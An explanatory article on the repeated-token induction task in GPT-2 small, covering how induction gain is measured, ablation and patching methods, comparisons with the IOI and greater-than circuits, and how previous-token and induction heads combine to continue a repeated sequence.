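# The repeated-token task in GPT-2 small as a test case for circuit analysis

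## What is the repeated-token task, and how is success on it measured?

The repeated-token task tests whether a language model can copy from its own input. A researcher writes out a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually chosen at random, twice in a row and measures how well the model predicts the second copy. GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the second copy almost perfectly. Researchers call this behaviour induction. The task matters in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights and internal activity produce its outputs, because a random sequence has no grammar, topic or facts to help the model, so it can predict the second copy accurately only by using the first.

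### From tokens to predictions

GPT-2 small has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, it assigns each token a probability of coming next. OpenAI trained it to assign high probability to the tokens that did come next.

Between input and output, each position carries a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Twelve layers then read from it and add to it without overwriting anything. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore writes the stream at any depth as an exact sum of the two starting vectors and what each earlier component added. This lets researchers remove one component's contribution and see what changes downstream.

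Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of 12 attention heads, which makes 144 in the whole model. These are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head consists of four matrices, each 768 by 64 in GPT-2 small. The query matrix turns the stream at the current position *i* into 64 numbers, *q*, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position *j* up to and including the current one into another 64, *k*. The head compares them by dot product and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

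A(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (q_i · k_j / √64)

The value matrix extracts another 64 numbers from each position. The head averages these across positions using the weights A, and the output matrix expands the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at position *i*. The query and key matrices therefore determine how much weight each position gets, while the value and output matrices determine what information the head copies from those positions into the stream.

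The second part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 3,072 neurons. Each neuron works on one position at a time. It takes the dot product of the stream with one learned vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and uses the output to scale a second learned vector, which it adds to the stream. Before the stream enters either part of the layer, an operation called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes components harder to study separately, because the effect of one component's output depends on how large all the others are.

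After the last layer, the model applies a final LayerNorm and then the unembedding, a matrix that maps 768 numbers to 50,257 scores called logits. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

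The usual measure of a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 nats when *p* is 1, 0.69 nats when *p* is one half, and 6.9 nats when *p* is one in a thousand.

### Building a prompt

A prompt in the repeated-token task consists of a start token (BOS, for "beginning of sequence"), a block of tokens such as "lamp", "river", "seven", "cloth", and then the same block again. The researcher draws each token in the block independently, so in the first block "lamp river" gives no information about whether "seven" comes next. In the second block, the model can predict "seven" after "river" because "seven" followed "river" in the first block.

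Real prompts are longer. Wang uses blocks of T = 128 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and averages over 32 prompts with a fresh block in each. There are about 10^601 such blocks, so remembering the training data doesn't help the model. At each token in the second block, the model can find the correct next token exactly 127 positions back (in general, T − 1).

The task still has two small flaws. First, independent draws sometimes pick the same token twice within a block, which makes the rule "find the current token's earlier occurrence, then continue from there" ambiguous at that point. With 128 draws from 50,257 tokens, this should happen in roughly 15% of prompts, or about five of the 32, and usually to a single token, which is too rare to matter much. Second, the first token of the second block is as unpredictable as any token before it, because nothing earlier in the prompt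 shows that a repetition is about to begin.

The heads that do the copying are called induction heads. In its summary of the work by Olsson and colleagues, the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, defines these heads by how they behave on a repeated random sequence of tokens.

### Induction gain

Wang scores the task by the induction gain, the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second:

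G = mean loss on first block − mean loss on second block

For the unmodified GPT-2 small, the two losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, a gain of 12.40 nats. A second set of random blocks in the same paper gave losses of 12.56 and 0.25 nats, a gain of 12.31. The figures come from a single preprint, but the agreement between the two sets suggests a sampling error of about a tenth of a nat, which is tiny compared with the gain.

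The second-block figure is easier to interpret. Since loss is −ln *p*, an average of 0.21 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.21, or about 0.81, on the correct token. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which a few very low probabilities can lower substantially.) The figure for tokens that the model could have copied may well be higher, because Wang's definition averages over "the predicted positions" of each block, which leaves unclear whether the unpredictable first token of the second block counts. If it does, and its loss is the usual 12.6 nats, it adds about 0.1 nats to the average. The other 127 tokens would then average 0.11 nats, a typical probability of about 0.89.

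GPT-2 small's loss on the first block is surprisingly high, at 12.61 nats. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82 nats, which is 1.79 nats lower. GPT-2 small therefore gives the token that comes next a typical probability of about one in 300,000, compared with one in 50,257 for the uniform model.

The measurement is correct. A model trained on ordinary text learns that some tokens are much more common than others, which raises its loss when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the next token is equally likely to be any of the four, the average loss is 1.82 nats, against ln 4 = 1.39 for a uniform guess. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the uniform distribution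 and the model's prediction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens in GPT-2 small. It reports that the less certain a model is, the closer its predictions come to the overall token frequencies in its training text. That result comes from a different model, Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, but the paper also identifies neurons in GPT-2 small that push its predictions towards or away from token frequencies. Applying the result to GPT-2 small's 12.61 nats is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

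Of the 12.40-nat gain, 1.79 nats reflect how badly ordinary word frequencies suit random tokens. An intervention that flattened the model's first-block predictions towards uniform would therefore lower the gain without affecting its ability to copy. For this reason, Wang reports the two losses as well as their difference. In his figures, another small model, Pythia-160m, has a larger gain than GPT-2 small but is much worse at copying. Its first-block loss is 24.55 nats and its second-block loss is 7.33, a gain of 17.22 nats, yet it gives the correct repeated token a typical probability of only about one in 1,500.

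When researchers intervene on a model, they usually report the share of the original gain that the intervention removed, 1 − G(after)/G(before). This share can exceed 100% if the second block becomes harder to predict than the first. It is also easy to misread because loss is logarithmic. For example, if an intervention leaves the first-block loss unchanged and raises the second-block loss from 0.21 to 6.41 nats, it removes half the gain. If the damage is even across tokens, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 0.81 to about 0.002. That is still nearly 500 times its first-block value, but the model is hardly copying half as well in any everyday sense. The gain would be the same if the model still copied half the tokens almost perfectly and failed completely on the other half.

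### Variants of the prompt and of the score

Stolfo and colleagues used ordinary web text instead of random tokens. They took 100 tokens from the C4 corpus and duplicated them to make a 200-token input, with 100 such inputs in all. GPT-2 small's average loss dropped sharply in the second copy, and so did the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Web text is closer to the model's training data, which is useful if random tokens might make the model behave strangely. But it makes the effect of repetition harder to measure. The first copy is already partly predictable, so there is less room for improvement. Common tokens such as "the" occur several times with different successors, so matching the current token alone no longer identifies a single next token. The model could also predict some of the second copy from grammar and general knowledge, without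 using the repetition.

Block length also varies. If T were fixed at 128, a head that always attended exactly 127 positions back would do as well as one that matched tokens. The strong performance at T = 100 is evidence against any such fixed-distance rule, although neither group set out to test for one.

The shortest variant in use repeats a short phrase. In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) test each model on 100 prompts such as "The cat sat. The cat", where the expected next word is "sat". Each prompt has only one prediction to score, and the match lies a few tokens back instead of a hundred or more. Short prompts are easy to inspect by eye, but a model can also more easily get them right without using the earlier phrase, since "sat" is a plausible word after "The cat" even if it hasn't appeared before.

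Manvi and Tajreen also use the logit of the expected word as a score, which takes little compute and needs no first block for comparison. But probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a drop in one logit is weak evidence about the probability unless the others stay the same. A common remedy is to measure the gap between the logits of the right answer and a specific wrong one. Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied circuit task in GPT-2 small. (The author of the communication map is a different Wang, Richard Zhe Wang.) In IOI the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time, although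 the right name's average probability was only 49%. Presumably much of the remaining probability went to words that were not names. Random tokens provide no natural wrong answer for this comparison, which is one reason to use loss here.

### A repetition failure that is something else

One well-known failure of large language models sounds like a variant of the task but is nearly its opposite. A model asked to repeat a single word, such as "poem", many times may eventually drift into unrelated text, sometimes from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to attention sinks. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, which seems to serve as a place for attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

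In LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, the first attention layer marks the first token, and one or two neurons in an early layer then respond to the mark by writing very large values into that token's residual stream. This causes later layers to attend heavily to the first token. The first layer can identify this token because its heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, and the first token has no others available. Tokens in a long run of identical tokens also get marked, because attending to other copies of a token gives much the same result as attending to the token itself. These repeated tokens then attract attention that they should not, and the model's output goes wrong. Yona and colleagues proved that, in the limit of an ever longer run, the last token becomes indistinguishable from a single token standing alone.

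These inputs differ from those of the repeated-token task. They repeat a single token, so there is no order to recover, and the models fail only after many copies: 450 in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in LLaMA-3. The repeated-token task repeats a varied sequence once, and GPT-2 small succeeds at it. Yona and colleagues also did not test GPT-2, and their proof covers models that bring in position only when they compare queries with keys. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to the residual stream before the first layer, so the first token's representation differs from those of later copies from the start. Their account may still hold for GPT-2 in some form.

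### Removing and swapping parts

A high score shows that GPT-2 small copies. To find out which parts do the copying, researchers change something inside the model and measure the score again. The crudest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative. The choice of replacement affects the result more than one might expect.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. To test head 5.1 (head 1 of layer 5, counting both from zero), a researcher sets the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream to zero at every position, runs the repeated prompt, and measures how much the second-block loss rises. This measurement can mislead because zero may be far from the head's usual output. Suppose a head adds about 5 units along some direction whatever the input, give or take 1 unit that depends on the text. Training has adjusted later components to the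 constant 5. Zeroing the head removes both contributions, and the damage may come mostly from losing the constant one. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small and suspected that this was a cause.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of texts, so the head in the example would still add 5 units, but its output would no longer vary. Wang applies it to the repeated-token task by freezing the head's 64 averaged values at their mean over all prompts and positions. The choice of texts matters because mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across them, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out for circuit tests generally. A separate average for each position, taken over repeated prompts, would preserve any signal of the form "this is the second block", because that is true at the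 same positions in every prompt. Wang's average also runs over positions, so it removes that signal. For IOI, Wang and colleagues avoided the same problem by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task.

A related method, resample ablation, replaces the component's output with its output on another randomly chosen input, and repeats this for many inputs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that mean ablation inserts an average output, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many different outputs, and that the two can give different results in a nonlinear network.

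In start-token ablation, Stolfo and colleagues forced chosen heads to put all their attention on the start token, reasoning that heads tend to attend there anyway when inactive. At the second "river" in the example above, the ablated head 5.1 therefore reads only from the start token. A token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the stream at the start token is the same in every prompt, and the ablated head adds the same vector everywhere. Like mean ablation, this replaces the head's output with a constant, but one close to what the head produces when inactive.

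Any ablation does some general harm, so Wang compares the result with the effect of removing five random sets of heads with the same number in each layer. Wang also checks how much the loss on ordinary text goes up. Without the random sets, a large drop in gain might only reflect the number of heads removed.

Patching replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt. In the earlier four-word example, cut off at the second "river", the answer is "seven". A corrupted version fills the first block with unrelated tokens, so that "river" has no earlier occurrence. In noising, the researcher saves the output of head 5.1 at the last position of the corrupted prompt and inserts it into a run of the original. If the probability of "seven" falls, the original prediction depended on that head. In denoising, the researcher inserts the head's output from the original run into the corrupted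 one and checks whether "seven" becomes more likely. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching and similar analyses, describes noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as one of sufficiency. The two can disagree when several heads do the same job, because removing one may change little even if that head could restore much of the prediction on its own.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer these paired prompts to zero or mean ablation, partly because the inserted values are ones the model produces itself and so tend to disturb it less. They count both kinds of ablation as patching. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead uses "ablation" for testing how important a component is and "patching" for testing how components affect one another. Usage is not settled, so it is safer to go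 by what a paper did than by what it calls the method.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their work on IOI, sends a change only along chosen routes, whereas ordinary patching lets it affect everything downstream. They ran the sentence about Mary and John, then ran it again with three random names replacing the originals. They passed a head's output from the second run only along its direct route to the logits, so the change did not affect any other head. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 this way sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary", which identified them as heads that write the answer directly. The same procedure can test whether one head feeds another. Claims about circuits need this kind of evidence because they describe how components are connected as well as which components are involved.

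## Why has the task become a standard test case?

Researchers can use ablation and patching to study almost any behaviour of a model, but they keep returning to repeated random tokens, partly for historical reasons and partly because the task's design saves them work at nearly every step.

### From toy models to GPT-2 small

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) first described induction heads, in a study of very small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. In two-layer models, these heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict it next. One-layer models had no induction heads, because the behaviour needs a head that uses the output of another head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues traced the mechanism through the weights and devised a weight-based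 test for such heads, but they used the term loosely, for heads in which several behaviours and mechanisms tended to occur together.

In the follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied whether induction heads matter in large models, where many layers and MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse. They needed a stricter definition, so they defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Anyone can check both properties by running the model. Heads meet the definition to varying degrees, but they found a clear subset that did so far more than chance would predict.

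This definition let Olsson and colleagues compare 34 transformers over the course of training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models also became much better at using context over that period. The researchers measured this by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and argued that induction heads might account for most of the improvement. They rated their evidence for this as causal in small models but only correlational in large ones. Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that an induction head does more than memorise and is closer to "implementing an algorithm".

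Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small while working out the circuit for IOI. Software then made the test routine. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released the same year, loads more than 40 open models and uses GPT-2 small as the example in its main demonstration. Its developers wanted researchers to see the result of an experiment as soon as possible after thinking of it, and the repeated-token test is one of the quickest such experiments to run.

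### What the design saves

Random tokens rule out memorised text, but Olsson and colleagues used them for a subtler reason, to distinguish induction from attention to words that would plausibly come next. If a passage contains "The cat sat on the mat" and ends with "The cat", a head that raises the probability of "sat" might be doing induction, or it might be attending to any earlier word that would make sense soon after "cat". In a random sequence no token makes more sense than another, so the second behaviour would not help predict the next token.

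Each prompt also provides many predictions to score, because every token after the first in the second block has a known right answer. A prompt with blocks of 128 tokens provides 127 predictions, compared with one for a sentence about Mary and John. Wang's 32 prompts of this length provide 4,064. Researchers don't have to write or label anything, and they can generate as many new prompts as they want at random.

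The first block is a baseline for the second. It contains the same tokens in the same order, and the model processes both blocks in one run, so the second block can't have a lower loss just because its tokens are easier. For IOI, by contrast, Wang and colleagues had to build a parallel set of sentences with unrelated names. One weakness of the baseline is that the second block always comes later in the prompt, so a model that did better at late positions for some unrelated reason would also show a gain. Such a reason is hard to think of when the tokens are random, and a prompt of the same length without a repetition would show whether this happens.

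Researchers also know in advance where an induction head should attend. With blocks of 50 tokens, the right position is always 49 tokens back. They can measure how much attention each head gives to that position and pick out candidates before running any interventions. A head that spread its attention evenly would give that position about 1.4% on average, so one that gives it 30% stands out.

OpenAI published GPT-2 small's weights, so any group can repeat another group's experiment on exactly the same model. The model is also small enough for exhaustive searches. Ablating each of its 144 heads separately takes 144 runs over the prompts, and ablating every pair takes 10,296. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, has 523,776 pairs, and each run takes far more compute. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, called GPT-2 small's size ideal for low-level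 study, but they had to design a simple task to get it to do any mathematics. The model can copy a repeated sequence without the task being simplified for it.

### The idea of a model organism

Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are cheap to keep, breed quickly, and are already well understood after a century of research. Biologists call such a species a model organism, and interpretability researchers have borrowed the term for models such as GPT-2 small. (In AI safety, the term often means a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it.) Olsson and colleagues made a similar comparison with neuroscience, where researchers learn about brains they can't fully trace by watching them develop, disturbing them in animals, and studying the effects of injuries, which are roughly the counterpart of ablation.

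Like a model organism in biology, a shared model and task let many research groups build on earlier results and check new methods against known facts. Researchers also hope that the findings will apply elsewhere. Fruit flies are informative about humans partly because the two share ancestors. Separately trained language models have only similar designs and training objectives in common, so researchers have to test each time whether a finding carries over.

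Olsson and colleagues' study of 34 models is good early evidence that induction heads carry over from one model to another, though the details of how they work may not. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism as more complex in larger models than in the two-layer case, but they think the core principle is the same. They use induction heads as a case study three times, for features, circuits and training, which gives some idea of how standard the example has become.

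### Comparison with IOI and greater-than

Researchers have studied two other tasks closely in GPT-2 small. In IOI, the answer is a single name, and Wang and colleagues described a circuit that finds it by a simple procedure. The circuit identifies the names in the sentence, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that remains. For the sentence about Mary and John, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads then steer the name-mover heads away from both occurrences of "John", and the name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

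The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, or 18% of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 1.1%, which counts each head separately at each token position. Induction heads have an unexpected role in detecting the repeated name. At the second "John" they attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and later heads use the result as a sign that "John" is a repeat. The circuit failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' tests. They also left the MLPs unexplained, even though the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

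Hanna and colleagues designed the greater-than task. The model is given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Since many answers are right, they scored the model by adding up the probabilities of the valid years and subtracting those of the invalid ones. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

In the circuit described in "How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?", seven attention heads pass the start year to the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, and the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the probabilities of later years. To test the circuit, the researchers gave the real start year only to the circuit and a year ending in "01" to the rest of the model, which preserved 89.5% of the original score. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%. This is strong evidence for the circuit on that kind of sentence, but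 the template allows only about 92,000 sentences (120 nouns and 768 start years). The researchers also had to leave out years such as 1700, which the tokenizer encodes as one token instead of two. Random prompts avoid this tokenization problem because researchers draw the tokens directly.

Four of the seven heads in the greater-than circuit (5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10) also appear in work on the repeated-token task. The two tasks are therefore not independent tests of an interpretability method, because a method that is good at finding these four heads has an advantage on both.

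Elhage and colleagues gave a nearly complete account of how two-layer models do the repeated-token task. In GPT-2 small, researchers have documented individual heads well, but there seems to be no agreed map of the connections between them. Part of the reason may be that these heads are defined by their behaviour, so a head can meet the definition whatever its inputs are. The papers on IOI and greater-than do give connections, which is probably why most comparisons of circuit-discovery methods, which search for such connections automatically, use those two tasks. Barez and colleagues also use the IOI dataset as their example when they explain how researchers find a circuit for a whole task.

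### Recent use

The repeated-token task is still used mainly to label heads. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) changes GPT-2 small and three larger models. To find induction heads, they repeated a block of 50 random tokens and kept the heads that attended most to the expected position. This procedure identified 24 to 26 heads in the fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small.

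They then compared these heads with the ones that mattered for each fine-tuning task. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was highest for CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, at 16.66%. Li and colleagues suggest that such questions may need the kind of pattern matching that induction heads do. The percentage is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so with 24 induction heads and 109 task heads, it corresponds to 19 shared heads. But 109 is about three-quarters of the model's heads, so 24 heads chosen at random would share about 18 with them. For SST-2, which involves judging whether film reviews are positive, the same calculation gives 2 shared heads, against about 13 by chance. Induction heads seem to matter more for CoQA than for SST-2, but the overlap on CoQA is about what chance would produce.

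Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues used a similar test in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored the heads on two copies of a sequence of 1,000 common tokens. In a separate experiment, they showed each model 500 common words in random order, followed by a word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability it gave to the word that had come next in the list. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, that probability was 0.42% with the highest-scoring head removed and 0.02% with the top 100 removed. Removing random heads instead usually raised the probability.

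Their induction scores are puzzling, however. The averages ranged from 0.26 to 0.54 across the models, and most heads within a model had similar scores. A head that spread its attention evenly over such a prompt would score below 0.001. If the averages are accurate, nearly every head would be an induction head, which is hard to reconcile with the distinct subset that Olsson and colleagues found. The ablations are better evidence that the highest-scoring heads do something special.

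### The cost of random tokens

The main drawback of the design is that random tokens don't resemble the text that models learn from. A uniform draw is as likely to pick the rarest token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary as it is to pick "the". In a tutorial for Penzai, another interpretability library, the developers note that uniformly random tokens tend to confuse Gemma because it learned from natural text. GPT-2 small copies such tokens well, but its heads may still behave differently on ordinary sentences. A head could copy rare tokens but do little on ordinary text, or it could copy names and phrases but do badly on a random list.

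The test also covers only exact repetition. Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads in large models can match similar tokens as well as identical ones. In translation, for example, such a head might find the French equivalent of the current English word, look at the French word that follows it, and raise the probability of that word's English equivalent. A random list contains few useful similarities, so a head could do well on the test with or without this ability.

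Researchers can make the prompts more natural, but they lose some control. Li and colleagues excluded only the first 100 vocabulary entries, to avoid special and reserved tokens, which leaves the prompts almost as unnatural as before. Common words have associations, so in their word-list experiment Bajaj and colleagues averaged over 5,000 random orders to keep pairs such as "blue" and "sky" from distorting the results. The duplicated web text that Stolfo and colleagues used is the most natural of these prompts and the least controlled.

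## How can two attention heads continue a repeated sequence?

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors, prefix matching (attending to the right position) and copying (raising the logit of the token there). The definition does not cover how the head finds that position. In the standard explanation, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic traced in two-layer models, an earlier head supplies the information needed to find it.

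### Following the sequence A B C D A

Suppose a prompt contains a start token, the block A B C D, and then A again. The model should predict B next.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. In principle it can do this using only the position vectors. GPT-2 small has 1,024 of them, and they lie roughly along a helix. Moving back one position is therefore roughly the same rotation anywhere in the text, so one pair of query and key matrices can pick out the preceding position. Elhage and colleagues make a similar argument for position vectors built from sine waves.

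At B, this head attends to A, reads A's vector, and adds a transformed copy of it to the stream. The stream at B then holds B's own vector and one that encodes "the previous token was A". The transformation matters because later heads have to distinguish this from "the current token is A". The head does the same at every position, whether or not the sequence repeats.

| Position | Current token | Previous token | Matches a query for A? |
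|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | D | C | no |
| 5 | A | D | no |

In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 5 from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the previous-token vectors, so the best match is at position 2. Position 1 also holds an A, but the start token came before it, so its key doesn't match. The head then copies B's own vector from position 2 into the stream at position 5, in a form that the unembedding converts into a higher logit for B.

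If B does come next, the query for B matches the key at C, and the model predicts C. The two heads can copy the whole block this way, one token at a time. At the end of the second block they would begin a third, because the query for D matches the key at the second A. In the first block, a query usually matches nothing. When that happens, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the start token and have little effect.

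### Why one head isn't enough

A head's score for a pair of positions depends only on the residual stream at those two positions, which in the first layer contains only the two tokens and their positions. Suppose the sequence A B C D A becomes C B A D A by swapping the first and third tokens. The right continuation changes from B to D. But both sequences have B at position 2, D at position 4 and A at position 5, so from position 5, a first-layer head gives position 2 the same score in both, and likewise position 4. It can't favour position 2 in one sequence and position 4 in the other. The same is true of every head in that layer, since they all read the stream as it was before the layer began.

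The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied relied on cruder patterns they called skip-trigrams, in which a head attends from the current token to an earlier one and raises the logit of a third. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and making those tokens more likely. This helps little when the tokens are random. Skip-trigrams also produce odd errors. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because it handles each pair of tokens separately.

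One of these patterns resembles induction. The tokenizer encodes some names as a single token after a space but splits them otherwise, so "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier, unsplit "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This mechanism relies on learned spellings, so it would fail on two arbitrary tokens.

Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They gave each head a learned number *a*, between 0 and 1, and replaced its key at position *j* with a mixture:

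new k_j = a · k_j + (1 − a) · k_(j−1)

This gives every head access to the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models showed a sharp improvement in using context, which ordinary one-layer models never show, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't improve in this way because they lack information about the preceding token.

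### The QK and OV matrices

A head's four matrices combine into two: the QK matrix, which governs where the head attends, and the OV matrix, which governs what it copies. If x_i is the stream at position *i*, then

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / 8, where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

output(i) = sum over j ≤ i of A(i, j) · W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ

The 8 (√64) and the attention weights A(i, j) are defined as before. These formulas leave out the bias terms and treat LayerNorm as a fixed rescaling. Holding the attention weights fixed at their recorded values makes the head's output a linear function of the residual stream, which is much easier to analyse.

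In a first-layer head, W_QK and W_OV can be converted almost directly into tables over pairs of tokens. Multiplying W_QK by the token embeddings on both sides gives a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token. Multiplying W_OV by the embeddings on the input side and the unembedding on the output side gives a table of how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. For GPT-2 small's vocabulary, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

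An induction head needs one more ingredient. Write e_A for A's embedding, p_2 for the vector of position 2, and M for the previous-token head's OV matrix. Ignoring the other heads and the position information that M also copies, the stream at B is

x_2 = e_B + p_2 + M e_A

The part of the query at the second A that comes from the token itself then gives a score (before the division by 8) of

e_Aᵀ W_QK x_2 = e_Aᵀ W_QK e_B + e_Aᵀ W_QK p_2 + e_Aᵀ W_QK M e_A

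Any first-layer head can use the first two terms, but the last exists only because an earlier head has written to the stream at B. This is called K-composition, where one head's output changes the keys of a later head. For the mechanism to work on arbitrary tokens, the product W_QK M has to give a high score when the tokens on either side of it are the same and a low score when they differ. Both matrices map 768 dimensions through 64, so they can't preserve a token's vector perfectly, but they only need to preserve enough for the right match to score higher than the others.

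In Q-composition, an earlier head's output changes what a later head's query matches, and in V-composition it changes what the later head copies. Two heads linked by V-composition behave like one extra head, with attention pattern A₂A₁ and OV matrix W_OV,₂ W_OV,₁. For example, two previous-token heads could together move information forward by two positions. When Elhage and colleagues removed the V-composition from a two-layer model while holding its attention patterns fixed, the loss changed little. That experiment didn't test Q- or K-composition, since both work by changing the attention patterns.

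The same formulas provide a way to identify induction heads from the weights. A matrix that copies tokens should tend to raise each token's own logit. The effects of tokens on their own logits lie on the diagonal of the token-to-logit table, and their sum equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues. A copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones. The same reasoning applies to the matching term that K-composition creates.

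"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that every induction head in its two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The paper identified these heads partly by their strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee the result, because a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues still don't prove that a head copies, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it supposedly copies.

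### How strong the match has to be

The softmax turns a higher score into more attention, but the right position has to compete with every other position in the prompt. Suppose it scores *s* above each of N − 1 equal alternatives. Its attention weight is then

w = e^s / (e^s + N − 1)

With N = 100, a score advantage of s = 5 gives the match a weight of 0.60, and s = 8 gives it 0.97. The match gets half the attention at s = ln 99, or about 4.6. These scores have already been divided by 8, so s = 8 means a difference of 64 in the original dot products.

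Longer prompts need a stronger match. With N = 256, about the length of Wang's prompts, an advantage of 5 gives a weight of only 0.37, while 8 still gives 0.92. Each time N doubles, the advantage must grow by about 0.69 to keep the weight the same. More repetition partly offsets the effect of length. In the third copy of a block, the query matches two earlier positions, both holding the correct next token. If each has an advantage of 5 over 98 others, their combined weight is 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a single match. Elhage and colleagues showed their induction heads working on a random sequence repeated three times.

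The start token usually scores higher than the other alternatives to a match. Suppose it scores 5 higher than an ordinary token. In the first block, where nothing matches, it gets 60% of the attention. When a match appears that scores 8 higher than an ordinary token, the match gets 92% and the start token about 5%. A head can therefore be inactive most of the time and still respond strongly to a repetition.

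The difference between an attention weight of 0.60 and one of 0.97 can have a large effect on the predicted probability. Suppose all 50,257 tokens start with equal logits and one head raises the right token's logit in proportion to its attention. To reach a probability of 0.81, GPT-2 small's typical figure for the second block, that logit has to rise by about 12.3. If a weight of 0.97 produces this rise, a weight of 0.60 raises the logit by only 7.6, which gives a probability of about 0.04. In a real model, several heads can raise the same logit, so no single head has to produce the whole increase.

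A strong match also creates a problem for methods that judge importance by gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. The gradient of the weight with respect to *s* is w(1 − w), which is 0.24 at a weight of 0.60 but only 0.03 at 0.97. As the weight on B approaches 1, small changes in the key affect it less. Elhage and colleagues point out that these methods may therefore assign little importance to the first A, even though B's key matches only because A came before it.

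### A different route to the same position

GPT-2 small could also locate B by using positions instead of previous tokens. At the second A, a duplicate-token head attends to the first A and copies its position vector, p_1, into the residual stream at position 5. An induction head in a later layer then turns p_1 into a query that matches the key at position 2, and copies B as before. If the position vectors form a helix, moving forward one position is again roughly the same rotation everywhere.

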